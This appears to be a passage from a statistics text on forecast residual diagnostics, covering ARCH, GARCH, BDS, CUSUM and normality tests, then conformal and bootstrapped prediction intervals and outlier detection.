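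Volatility clustering is very common in financial data. Mahdi fitted autoregressions to the weekly returns of 92 large American companies from 1993 to 2007, with 781 observations each. The McLeod-Li test rejected the fitted model at the 5% level for 74 companies, when about five rejections would be expected by chance. *portes* (2020), a paper on an R package for portmanteau tests, gives the example of Intel's monthly returns from 1973 to 2003. The returns are not significantly autocorrelated over ten lags (p = 0.26), but their squares are.

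Squaring discards the sign of each residual, so the McLeod-Li test can miss a pattern in which falls lead to larger errors than rises do. Mahdi's combined tests add the correlations between residuals and squared residuals at different dates, and rejected the model for 81 of the 92 companies. For Apple, the McLeod-Li p-value was 0.41 and the combined test's was below 0.01. The comparison slightly favours the combined test because Mahdi used the better of two versions.

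### Engle's ARCH test

Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, approached the same problem through regression. In his ARCH model, the variance of the next error, $h_t$, depends on the last $p$ squared errors:

$$h_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 e_{t-1}^2 + \dots + \alpha_p e_{t-p}^2$$

If $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_p$ are all zero, the variance is constant. The test of that hypothesis has three steps:

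1. Fit the forecasting model and square its residuals.
2. Regress each squared residual on a constant and the $p$ squared residuals before it.
3. Multiply the $R^2$ of this regression by $T$ and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom.

Engle applied the ARCH test to the residuals of a regression for British inflation over 77 quarters from 1958 to 1977. A test for autocorrelation up to lag 6 found no significant autocorrelation, with a statistic of 4.53 against a critical value of 12.59. The ARCH test with four lags gave 15.2 against a critical value of 9.49, with a p-value of about 0.004. The squared residuals from the previous four quarters explained about a fifth of the variance in the current squared residual.

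The same test with only one lag was not significant. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends reporting results for several lag lengths to check that the conclusion does not depend on a single choice of lag length.

Engle then fitted an ARCH model to the inflation residuals. The standard deviation of its one-quarter-ahead forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 2.2%. With a constant variance, five residuals fell outside the two-standard-deviation intervals, close to the expected 3.5, but all five were in the turbulent period between early 1974 and mid-1976. With the ARCH variances, three fell outside, and they were much more spread out.

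### A GARCH model changes the intervals

An ARCH model needs many weights if volatility changes slowly. Tim Bollerslev's generalized version, GARCH, dates from 1986 and usually needs only three parameters. The GARCH(1,1) model is

$$e_t = \sqrt{h_t}\,\xi_t, \qquad h_t = \omega + \alpha e_{t-1}^2 + \beta h_{t-1}$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Each period's variance is a constant, plus a share of the latest squared error, plus a share of the previous variance. If $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, the variance keeps returning to a long-run level of $\sigma^2 = \omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$.

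When the forecaster predicts $e_t$, $h_t$ is already known and $\xi_t$ averages zero. The expected value of $e_t$ is therefore zero in both calm and turbulent periods, and the point forecast stays the same. Only the prediction interval changes, to $\pm 1.96\sqrt{h_t}$ around the forecast if the $\xi_t$ are normal. (A later section covers heavy tails that remain after this adjustment.)

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revised BDS Test*, fitted this model to about 500 daily returns on CREF, an American retirement fund that holds shares. With returns in percent, the estimates were $\omega = 0.0163$, $\alpha = 0.044$ and $\beta = 0.917$, which give a long-run standard deviation of 0.65%. Suppose volatility is at that level and the fund then falls 2% in a day. The next day's variance is

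$$0.0163 + 0.044 \times 4 + 0.917 \times 0.42 \approx 0.58$$

so the standard deviation rises to 0.76%, and the 95% interval widens from ±1.27% to ±1.49%. The naive forecast itself does not change.

The effect then fades at a rate set by $\alpha + \beta$. The expected variance $j$ days ahead is

$$\sigma^2 + (\alpha+\beta)^{j-1}(h_{T+1} - \sigma^2)$$

With $\alpha + \beta = 0.961$, half of the extra variance disappears in about 17 trading days. The error variance of a naive forecast a month ahead is the sum of the daily variances over that month, so its interval widens by a smaller percentage than the one-day interval.

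Modelling the variance can change a model's point forecast by changing its estimated weights. Fitting the mean and variance together gives less influence to volatile periods, where each observation is less informative. In Engle's inflation regression, this cut the weight on the previous quarter's inflation from 0.33 to 0.16. The naive forecast has no estimated weights, so modelling the variance does not change its point forecast.

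After fitting a GARCH model, the forecaster divides each residual by $\sqrt{h_t}$ and tests the squares again. The McLeod-Li critical values no longer apply exactly, because fitting the variance removes some of the autocorrelation in the squares. Li and Mak (1994) derived a test for this case. In Mahdi's simulations with five lags and a correct GARCH(1,1) model, the Li-Mak test gave somewhat too few false alarms at the 5% level: 2.8% for series of 100 values and 3.2% for series of 300. On the weekly returns of the insurance broker Aon, it accepted both a one-lag and a two-lag ARCH model, while Mahdi's combined test accepted only GARCH(1,1).

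### The BDS test

The BDS test checks for dependence of any form. It is named after William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman, who built it from a measure that physicists used to study chaotic systems. *Statistical dependence* (2018) traces that measure to a 1983 paper by Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia.

A chaotic series can look random although a fixed rule generates it. Take a series between -1 and 1 that follows

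$$e_t = 1 - 2|e_{t-1}|$$

Suppose the residuals follow the rule $e_t = 1 - 2|e_{t-1}|$. Starting from 0.37, the next values are 0.26, 0.48, 0.04, 0.92 and -0.84. For almost any starting point, the long-run autocorrelation is zero at every lag. $e_t$ rises with $e_{t-1}$ when $e_{t-1}$ is negative and falls as $e_{t-1}$ increases when it is positive. These effects cancel in the correlation, but a forecaster who knows the rule can still predict the next value exactly.

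The BDS test uses the fact that if a series follows a rule, similar histories lead to similar next values:

1. Choose a run length $m$, usually 2 to 5, and a distance $\epsilon$, often half the standard deviation of the residuals.
2. Calculate $C_1$, the share of all pairs of residuals that are within $\epsilon$ of each other.
3. List every run of $m$ consecutive residuals. Two runs match if their first values are within $\epsilon$ of each other, their second values are too, and so on. Calculate $C_m$, the share of all pairs of runs that match.
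4. Compare $C_m$ with $C_1^m$. For independent residuals the two should be nearly equal, because each position in the run matches with probability $C_1$ regardless of the others.
5. Divide $\sqrt{T}(C_m - C_1^m)$ by its estimated standard deviation, and reject independence at the 5% level if the result is outside ±1.96.

In the chaotic series, about 27% of pairs of single values match. About 15% of pairs of two-value runs match, compared with about 7% if the values were independent. The rate is higher because when two values are close, the values that follow them are often close too.

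The main weakness is a high rate of false alarms in short series. Neighbouring runs overlap, so they share some residuals, but the original theory treated all pairs of runs as if they were independent. Luo and colleagues corrected for the overlap and compared the two versions on independent normal data. At the 5% level, the false alarm rates were:

| Length of series | BDS, runs of 2 | Revised, runs of 2 | BDS, runs of 3 | Revised, runs of 3 |
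|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.8% | 5.1% | 22.3% | 4.5% |
| 600 | 8.9% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.3% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The false alarms also make the original test look more powerful than it is. Using runs of two at the 10% level, it rejected independence in 38% of 200-value series from a GARCH model with weak clustering, but also in 26% of independent series. The revised test had false alarms at the intended 10% and detected the clustering in only 21% of the GARCH series. With 1,000 values, the original test detected it 76% of the time and the revised test 72%.

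Forecasters also use BDS to check the residuals of a fitted GARCH model after dividing by $\sqrt{h_t}$. Luo and colleagues found that estimating the GARCH parameters distorts the result. With 1,000 values and runs of three, the original test rejected the correct model 29% of the time at the 5% level, and the revised test 22%. Taking the logarithm of the squared residuals first lowered these rates to 7.6% and 5.3%. But squaring discards the signs, so the test can no longer detect a pattern in the direction of the errors.

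*Don't bleach chaotic data* objects to using BDS on residuals at all. "Bleaching" means removing the linear autocorrelation from a series before testing it, and the paper reports that BDS then loses its original power. It recommends applying BDS to the original data and comparing the result with those from surrogates, which are artificial series that share the data's linear features but are otherwise random. This helps establish whether a series is nonlinear, but not whether a particular forecasting model has already captured the nonlinearity.

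### Neural networks and thresholds

A test designed for one form of dependence usually has more power against that form than the BDS test does. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, based a test for nonlinearity in the mean on neural networks, which can approximate many kinds of curve. The test fits a linear model, passes its predictors through several S-shaped functions with randomly chosen weights, and checks whether the outputs help explain the residuals. The weights are random because, if the linear model is correct, they have no true values to estimate. As a result, two analysts with different random draws can get different p-values from the same data. Lee, Xi and Zhang (2013), in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, developed a version that uses many random functions instead of a few.

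*Power of the Neural Network Linearity Test* (Teräsvirta, Lin and Granger, 1993) removes the need for random weights by replacing the S-shaped functions with squares, cubes and products of the predictors. This version is simpler and had more power overall in simulations. With one lag, the forecaster regresses $e_t$ on $e_{t-1}$, $e_{t-1}^2$ and $e_{t-1}^3$. If the linear model is correct, $T R^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one each for the squared and cubed terms, and the 5% critical value is 5.99.

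For the chaotic series above, the linear term explains none of the variance, but the squared term explains 94%. The remaining 6% is unexplained because a parabola doesn't exactly fit the sharp corner in the rule. With 200 values, the statistic would be about 187.

A threshold model fits that corner exactly. It uses one linear equation when an earlier value is below a threshold and another when it is above. The chaotic rule is a threshold model with a threshold of zero:

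$$e_t = \begin{cases} 1 + 2e_{t-1} & \text{if } e_{t-1} < 0 \\ 1 - 2e_{t-1} & \text{if } e_{t-1} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

To test for a threshold model, the forecaster fits separate lines on each side of the threshold and checks whether they differ significantly. If the threshold is unknown, the forecaster usually tries many candidates and keeps the one with the largest test statistic. The critical value must then be higher than for a single test, and it typically comes from simulation. For models that switch gradually between the two equations, a regression on powers of past values works well and avoids the search.

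Granger and Lee (1999) report that none of the 11 nonlinearity tests compared in the 1993 simulations, including McLeod-Li and BDS, was best in all the situations considered. Power can be high even in short series when the dependence is strong. *The quantile spectral density and comparison based tests for nonlinear time series (2011)* simulated an autoregressive and an ARCH series with the same autocorrelations. Its test, which compares the full distributions of values at different lags, distinguished them nearly 100% of the time with 100 or 500 values, except at the weakest dependence with 100 values.

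### What a rejection leaves open

None of these tests identifies the model that produced the data. The squares of the chaotic series have an autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag 1, so with 200 values a one-lag McLeod-Li statistic would be about 12.5, well above the critical value of 3.84. A forecaster who took this as evidence of volatility clustering would fit a GARCH model and adjust the intervals, even though a better point forecast would have eliminated the errors.

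The same confusion can arise with less artificial data. *Testing for time-varying properties under misspecified conditional mean and variance (2019)* cites a 2007 result by Balke and Kapetanios that ignoring nonlinearity in the mean creates spurious changes in variance. In the paper's own simulations, the problem was clearer in longer series. Engle also warned that a significant ARCH test might reflect omitted variables or structural change.

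Volatility clustering also makes tests for a nonlinear mean produce too many false positives, for much the same reason it affects the Ljung-Box test. A forecaster who suspects both a nonlinear mean and changing variance can use standard errors that allow for the changing variance, then check whether the nonlinear model forecasts better on new data. If only the variance changes, the nonlinear terms won't improve the point forecasts.

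### CUSUM tests for a change over time

Brown, Durbin and Evans published two tests in 1975 for whether a regression stays the same throughout the data. Both use recursive residuals. A recursive residual is the error of a one-step forecast whose parameters come only from earlier data, scaled so that all of them have the same variance if the model is stable. For the mean forecast it is

$$w_t = (y_t - \bar{y}_{t-1})\sqrt{\frac{t-1}{t}}$$

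where $\bar{y}_{t-1}$ is the average of the first $t-1$ values. For the naive forecast, the recursive residuals are the ordinary residuals.

The CUSUM test adds up the recursive residuals from the start and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$W_t = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j \le t} w_j$$

This sum fluctuates around zero if the model is stable and climbs if the forecasts become consistently too low. With $n$ recursive residuals, the 5% limits are two straight lines that start at about $\pm 0.95\sqrt{n}$ and widen to $\pm 2.84\sqrt{n}$ at the end. The test rejects stability if the sum crosses either line.

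This test can easily miss a moderate change. Suppose a naive forecast leaves 100 residuals, and halfway through, the average change in the series rises from zero to half a standard deviation. The sum ends at about 25 on average, but the limit at that point is 28.4. By large-sample theory, the test detects the change only about 40% of the time. If a forecaster had a reason, such as a price rise, to suspect that date in advance, comparing the averages of the two halves would detect the change about 70% of the time.

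The CUSUM of squares test looks for a change in variance. It tracks the share of the total squared error that has accumulated by time $t$:

$$S_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} w_j^2}{\sum_{j \le n} w_j^2}$$

If the variance is constant, $S_t$ stays near the line $t/n$. For independent normal errors, the 5% limits in a long series are about $1.92/\sqrt{n}$ above and below that line. If the standard deviation doubles halfway through 500 residuals, the first half contributes a fifth of the total squared error, so $S_t$ is about 0.2 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, far outside the limits of ±0.086 around the line.

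Neither test is designed to detect autocorrelation that changes sign, as in the earlier example with 0.3 in one half and -0.3 in the other. The simplest check is to calculate the autocorrelations separately for each half.

### Variance breaks that look like volatility clustering

The doubled standard deviation also produces a significant McLeod-Li test, although the residuals are independent. Suppose the variance is 1 in the first 250 residuals and 4 in the next 250. The overall average of the squares is 2.5, so squares in the first half tend to be below it and those in the second half above it. Neighbouring squares are nearly always in the same half, which makes them positively correlated. For normal residuals, the autocorrelation of the squares is

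$$\frac{1.5^2}{19.25} \approx 0.12$$

at short lags, where 1.5 is the distance of each half's average from 2.5 and 19.25 is the overall variance of the squares. Over ten lags, this adds more than 60 to the McLeod-Li statistic, against a critical value of 18.31.

The autocorrelation plot of the squares may not show which explanation is right. The autocorrelations decline very slowly with the lag after a single break, and they also decline slowly, by about 4% per lag, in the GARCH model for the CREF fund.

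Volatility clustering can also look like a break. Under the CREF model, the variance returns to the same long-run level but can stay high or low for weeks. By large-sample theory, the usual CUSUM of squares limits would signal a break in more than 80% of long series from this model. Versions of the test that allow for correlation between the squares reduce the problem but may not remove it. *Robust Nonparametric Testing for Structural Changes in Multivariate Volatility via Multiple Quantiles (2026)* reports that some tests for volatility changes reject too often when ARCH effects are strongly persistent, and that the excess rejections decline slowly as the series gets longer.

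Gradual changes in variance cause similar errors. *Testing for breaks in variance structures with smooth changes (2017)* simulated series whose variance changed smoothly, without abrupt breaks. At the 5% level, a standard test falsely detected a break in 24.0% of series with 50 values, 57.4% with 100 and 90.2% with 200. For a modified test that allows for smooth change, the rates were 1.0%, 2.9% and 5.5%.

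The prediction intervals depend on whether the change in variance is treated as a break or as clustering. In the example with 500 residuals, the standard deviation of the whole series is 1.58. A 95% interval based on it would contain about 88% of values after the break, when the true standard deviation is 2. A GARCH model would adapt to the higher variance for the next forecast, but its intervals for later dates would move back towards the long-run level. If the break is permanent, it is better to estimate the variance only from data after it.

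To tell the two apart, a forecaster can split the series at the suspected break and test the squares within each part. Autocorrelation due only to the break should disappear, while autocorrelation from clustering should remain. The shorter parts give the test less power, so finding no autocorrelation is only weak evidence against clustering. In Engle's inflation data, the standard deviation of his forecasts averaged about 0.6% in the late 1960s and 1.5% from 1974 on. The increase could reflect either clustering or a lasting change in the economy, and 77 quarters are too few to separate the two reliably.

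## Do the residuals need to be normally distributed?

A point forecast can be as good as possible even if its residuals are far from normal. Suppose we generate each residual by subtracting 1 from an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most residuals are then slightly negative and a few are large and positive, so their histogram looks nothing like a bell curve. But past residuals contain no information about the next one, so predicting that it will be zero gives the lowest possible mean squared error.

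The shape of the residual distribution can still affect which single number to forecast, because the mean minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error. In this example the median is 0.31 below the mean, so a forecaster judged on absolute error can subtract 0.31 from every forecast, which reduces the average absolute error by about 6%.

Prediction intervals depend on the shape more directly. With the exponential residuals, a normal 95% interval (±1.96 standard deviations) contains 94.8% of outcomes, close to the target, but all the misses are above the upper limit. A shop that stocks up to that limit would run out 5.2% of the time instead of 2.5%. With symmetric long tails, the error depends on the level of the interval. If the residuals follow Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a normal 80% interval contains 84% of outcomes, a 95% interval contains 94.7%,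 and a 99% interval contains 97.9%, so it misses about twice as often as it should.

### Reading a histogram and a quantile-quantile plot

A histogram shows the overall shape, but its appearance depends on the bin width, and the tails contain few residuals. A quantile-quantile plot (Q-Q plot) shows the tails more clearly. To draw one, the forecaster sorts the $T$ residuals and plots the $i$-th smallest against the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $(i-0.5)/T$. Normal residuals give points close to a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. With 200 residuals, the smallest should be about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so if it is 4 below, its point is well under the line.

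| Histogram | Q-Q plot | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Long right tail only | Both ends above the line | Changes proportional to the level of the series |
| Two long tails | Left end below the line, right end above | Outliers, changing variance or a heavy-tailed distribution |
| Two humps | Steep in the middle, flatter on each side | A mixture of two regimes |
| Pile-up at zero | A horizontal run of points at zero | Counts with many zeros, or a price that rarely changes |

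Skewed residuals often mean the series needs a transformation. For example, if sales are equally likely to rise or fall by a factor of 1.25, then from a level of 100 they go up by 25 or down by 20. On a logarithmic scale, the two moves are the same size.

Two humps in the residual histogram are worth investigating because they may come from something the forecaster knows in advance. Suppose one-week promotions raise sales by 40 units. The residuals from the mean forecast have one hump for ordinary weeks and another for promotion weeks. The residuals from the naive forecast have three, because sales jump by 40 when a promotion starts, drop by 40 when it ends and otherwise change little. If the promotion dates are known, adding them to the model improves the point forecast. If sales instead switch between levels at random and without warning, only the prediction intervals can improve.

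Residuals typically pile up at zero for products that rarely sell. If a spare part has a one-in-ten chance of selling each month, independent of other months, at least 81% of the naive forecast's residuals are exactly zero. No transformation can spread out identical values, and a normal interval around a forecast of zero includes negative sales, so such a series needs a distribution for counts.

### Jarque-Bera, Shapiro-Wilk and Anderson-Darling

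The Jarque-Bera test measures two features of the shape. If $m_j$ is the average of $(e_t - \bar{e})^j$, the skewness and excess kurtosis are

$$S = \frac{m_3}{m_2^{3/2}}, \qquad K = \frac{m_4}{m_2^2} - 3$$

Both are zero for a normal distribution. $S$ is negative when the left tail is longer, and $K$ is positive when the tails are heavier than normal. The test statistic is

$$JB = \frac{T}{6}\left(S^2 + \frac{K^2}{4}\right)$$

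*A Neural Network-Based Approach to Normality Testing for Dependent Data* (Kim, Genton and colleagues, 2023) gives the variances for independent normal data as about $6/T$ for $S$ and about $24/T$ for $K$. The statistic is therefore the sum of two squared, roughly standard normal variables, and its 5% critical value is 5.99.

For 200 residuals with a skewness of -0.5 and an excess kurtosis of 2,

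$$JB = \frac{200}{6}\left(0.25 + \frac{4}{4}\right) \approx 41.7$$

The test clearly rejects normality. Skewness contributes 8.3 to the test statistic and the heavy tails 33.3. The effect on the intervals is more modest. The Cornish-Fisher expansion, which corrects normal limits for skewness and kurtosis, puts the limits of a 95% interval at about -2.30 and +1.82 standard deviations instead of ±1.96. At 99% they are about -3.68 and +2.74 instead of ±2.58, so the error in the limits is serious mainly for someone preparing for a rare fall. This error also shrinks as the forecast horizon grows. A naive forecast's error at 12 steps is the sum of 12 shocks, and if the shocks are independent, its skewness is only -0.14 and its excess kurtosis 0.17.

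The statistic is proportional to $T$, so the same skewness and kurtosis in 28 residuals would give 5.8 and pass. The chi-squared approximation is also poor in short series, because the distribution of the sample kurtosis approaches the normal slowly. *Testing for Normality with Neural Networks* (2020) describes Urzúa's 1996 correction, which replaces the approximate means and variances of $S$ and $K$ with exact ones.

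The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how straight the Q-Q plot is. Its statistic is

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i\, e_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - \bar{e})^2}$$

where $e_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest residual and the weights $a_i$ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for normal data, and the test rejects when it is too low.

The Anderson-Darling test compares $F_T(x)$, the share of standardized residuals at or below $x$, with the normal probability $\Phi(x)$:

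$$A^2 = T\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{[F_T(x) - \Phi(x)]^2}{\Phi(x)[1-\Phi(x)]}\, d\Phi(x)$$

The denominator gives more weight to gaps in the tails. A gap at the 1% point counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median.

A p-value from any of these tests is a poor measure of how far the residuals are from normal. In *R notebook*, Kushnarev applied Shapiro-Wilk to the residuals of several textbook models. For 31 yearly hare counts, $W$ was 0.935 and the p-value was 0.06. For about 240 monthly changes in the logarithm of the oil price, $W$ was 0.969, which is closer to normal, but the p-value was 0.00004. Kushnarev attributes the oil result to outliers. In both cases, a forecaster who needs intervals learns more from the Q-Q plot.

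### False alarms from autocorrelation and changing variance

All three tests assume independent residuals with the same variance. When Kim and colleagues simulated normal data on a spatial grid, all three tests gave more false alarms as the dependence between neighbouring points grew. *Normality Tests for Dependent Data* (Psaradakis and Vávra, 2020) reports the same for Jarque-Bera on time series. When each value was 0.8 times the previous one plus a normal shock, the test rejected normality in 9% of series with 100 values and 16% of those with 200, instead of the intended 5%.

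Autocorrelation makes the sample skewness $S$ and kurtosis $K$ more variable. In a long series, it multiplies the variance of $S$ by the sum of the cubed autocorrelations over all positive and negative lags, including the 1 at lag zero. For $K$, the multiplier is the sum of their fourth powers. With a weight of 0.8 on the previous residual, the multipliers are 3.1 and 2.4, and the Jarque-Bera test's false alarm rate rises to about a third as the series gets longer. With a weight of 0.3, they are only 1.06 and 1.02, so mild autocorrelation hardly matters. An extreme case is a monthly seasonal naive forecast for a random walk, whose residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.92. In a long series, Jarque-Bera would reject normality for these residuals more than half the time even if every shock were normal.

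Psaradakis and Vávra correct for this by simulation. They fit an autoregression, use it to generate many artificial series with normal shocks, and compare the observed statistic with those of the artificial series. This reduced the false alarm rates above to 4% and 7%. The corrected test can still miss heavy tails. With 200 values and shocks with an excess kurtosis of 3, it rejected normality only 20% of the time. Bai and Ng (2005), in *Tests for Skewness, Kurtosis, and Normality for Time Series Data*, also conclude that combining skewness and kurtosis remains useful if the variances allow for autocorrelation. However, they found testing kurtosis alone almost meaningless except for thin-tailed distributions.

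Changing variance is a more common problem. It produces heavy tails because it mixes wide and narrow normal distributions. In the previous section's example of 500 normal residuals, the standard deviation doubles halfway through. The average fourth power is $3 \times (1+16)/2 = 25.5$ and the average square is 2.5, so the excess kurtosis is $25.5/6.25 - 3 = 1.08$. That alone adds about 24 to the Jarque-Bera statistic, and the amount grows with the length of the series.

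In *Testing normality for unconditionally heteroscedastic macroeconomic variables*, Raïssi (2017) divides each residual by a smooth estimate of its standard deviation before testing, and gets the critical values by simulation. For US inflation over 132 quarters from 1983, the ordinary test rejected normality and the simulation-based one did not. Raïssi warns that a forecaster who believed the ordinary test might fit a heavy-tailed distribution and get the intervals wrong. It is therefore best to deal with autocorrelation and changing variance before judging the shape of the distribution.

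### Checking the whole predictive distribution

A forecaster who produces intervals at several levels is in effect predicting a whole distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) checks that distribution against what happened. If $F_t$ is the predicted cumulative distribution for time $t$, the PIT value is

$$u_t = F_t(y_t)$$

the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than the actual one. Suppose the naive forecast is 100 with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10, and the outcome is 112. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast, so $u_t = 0.885$. If the predicted distributions are right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

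Suppose 200 outcomes fall into ten bins of equal predicted probability, with these counts: 39, 18, 15, 14, 14, 14, 14, 15, 18 and 39. Each bin should hold about 20, give or take 8. The end bins hold nearly twice that, so outcomes fall in the tails too often and the predicted distribution is too narrow. The 80% interval, which covers the middle eight bins, contained 122 outcomes, or 61%. Normally distributed errors would produce these counts if the forecasts assumed a standard deviation of 10 and the true value were 15.

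A histogram with a hump in the middle means the forecast distribution is too wide. If the histogram slopes up to the right, outcomes are higher than predicted and the forecasts are biased. The check is most reliable on forecast errors, because a standard deviation estimated from the residuals will seem to fit those same residuals well. For counts, the forecaster can draw $u_t$ at random between $F_t(y_t-1)$ and $F_t(y_t)$, because otherwise the histogram is uneven even when the forecast is correct.

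A histogram of the PIT values can look even when the forecast has faults that cancel out. For example, the intervals may be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. Plotting the PIT values in time order would show them clustering near 0 and 1 in the volatile periods.

### Transforming the series

A logarithm suits a series whose changes are proportional to its level. The forecaster computes the interval on the log scale and converts its limits back. Suppose the latest value is 100 and the monthly changes in the logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.2. The naive forecast's 95% interval is

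$$100\,e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.2}, \quad \text{or } 68 \text{ to } 148$$

It extends further above the forecast than below and can never include negative values. The Box-Cox family covers milder transformations:

$$w_t = \frac{y_t^{\lambda} - 1}{\lambda}$$

with the logarithm at $\lambda = 0$, essentially a square root at $\lambda = 0.5$ and no change of shape at $\lambda = 1$. OTexts recommends plotting residuals against fitted values and considering a logarithm or square root if the spread changes with the level.

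When converting back to the original scale, the forecaster must again choose between the median and the mean. In the example, the median is still 100, so the naive forecast does not change. The mean is $100\,e^{0.2^2/2} = 102$ one month ahead and about 127 twelve months ahead. A forecaster who adds up forecasts for a budget needs the mean. Software may choose the mean automatically, as does the R package described in R-bloggers' *Non-Gaussian forecasting using fable* (2019), which reports an approximate mean for any transformation. The post recommends bootstrapped intervals if the residuals are still not normal after transformation.

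### Using past errors directly

Bootstrapped intervals use the residuals themselves instead of a normal curve. *Prediction intervals*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, describes the method. For a naive forecast, the forecaster adds a randomly chosen past residual to the last value, then adds another to the result, repeating this up to the forecast horizon. After simulating thousands of such paths, the forecaster takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points at each horizon as a 95% interval. The intervals reflect any skew or long tail in the residuals, but the method assumes that the residuals are uncorrelated and that future errors will resemble past ones. Picking residuals one at a time also removes any volatility clustering.

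At one step ahead, bootstrapping gives the same limits as the empirical quantile method, which reads them off the sorted residuals. With 200 residuals, the lower limit is roughly the fifth smallest. Because so few residuals determine it, the true probability of an outcome below it could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. For longer horizons, the forecaster can sort past forecast errors at each horizon separately.

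Conformal prediction adds a correction for the number of past errors. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster sets aside $n$ forecast errors that played no part in fitting the model and sorts them by absolute size. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning needs no normal curve. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of the old ones with probability of at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 90%. With 99 errors, $k$ is 90. With eight errors, $k$ is 9 and no finite interval qualifies. Because this version uses absolute errors, it produces symmetric intervals, and a forecaster with skewed errors should compute the two limits separately.

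The guarantee requires exchangeable errors, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Time series often violate this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage in simulations with a 90% target. The intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes for three stable processes, including one with volatility clustering. Even with that overall coverage, an interval of constant width is too narrow in volatile periods. When the mean of a series rose by one standard deviation just after the errors were collected, coverage fell to about 84%. The forecasting model in this test had fixed weights, whereas a naive forecast would have moved to the new level after one period.

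Adaptive conformal inference restored coverage to about 90% after the shift. It adjusts the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(0.1 - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% even if the series keeps changing.

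### Coverage on real series

Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested 90% intervals around naive and seasonal naive forecasts at up to 1,500 successive dates. A forecasting library called statsforecast computed intervals from two past errors per horizon, its default, and from ten. Manokhin's own package applied split conformal prediction to all the errors known at each date:

| Series and baseline | Two errors | Ten errors | All known errors |
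|---|---|---|---|
| US daily births, seasonal naive | 61.1% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Saugeen River daily flow, naive | 66.0% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, seasonal naive | 64.7% | 82.4% | 90.8% |

The low figures are close to what theory predicts. The larger of two exchangeable errors covers the next one only two thirds of the time. With ten errors, the library's limit was just above the second largest, which gives about 82% coverage, but a 90% interval has to extend to the largest. Correct coverage requires much wider intervals, and for the river the median width was seven times the default. Manokhin calls the study an illustration, and it did not include normal intervals.

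*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared normal intervals with several conformal methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using automatically selected ARIMA models (ARMA models that can also be fitted to the changes in a series). Normal intervals, split conformal intervals and adaptive conformal inference all reached the 90% target over a 12-month horizon. The statsforecast conformal intervals and two more elaborate conformal methods did not. The paper also compared the methods by the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus, at the 90% level, 20 times the distance by which any outcome falls outside it. Split conformal prediction did best and normal intervals came second, but the difference became statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series. For forecasts like these, a forecaster whose normal intervals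 already have the right coverage would gain little by replacing them.

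## Are the largest errors isolated events or a heavy tail?

If a few residuals are very large and each has its own cause, such as a typing error or a strike, the forecaster should correct the record or add a variable for the event, then base the prediction intervals on the remaining residuals. If the errors instead have a heavy-tailed distribution, more large ones will follow, and removing the large residuals makes the intervals too narrow.

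If the errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, on average one residual in 200 is more than 4.3 standard deviations from zero. With normal errors, only about one series of 200 residuals in 290 would contain such a value. The most extreme 0.5% of values account for about 29% of the t distribution's variance, so a forecaster who deletes the largest of 200 residuals as an isolated event narrows a prediction interval that assumes normal errors by about 15%.

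### Finding the outliers

The usual check is to divide each residual by the standard deviation of all the residuals and look for values beyond a limit. A limit of ±3 is too low for a long series. With 200 independent normal residuals, at least one falls outside it in 42% of series. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false alarm rate for the whole series by the number of residuals. For 200 residuals, the rate is 0.025% each, which raises the limit to ±3.66.

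*Model Diagnostics* applies this correction to the hare counts and oil prices from the previous section. For the 31 hare residuals, the limit is ±3.15, and the low values that stand out on the plot fall within it. For 241 months of oil prices, the limit is ±3.71, and Cryer and Chan conclude that the outliers early in the series appear to be real.

An outlier also inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among $T$ residuals, none can be more than $(T-1)/\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations from the mean. With ten residuals that is 2.85, so a limit of ±3 can never flag anything, however wrong the record. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, consider several remedies, including a scale based on medians:

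$$\hat{\sigma} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,|e_t - \tilde{e}|$$

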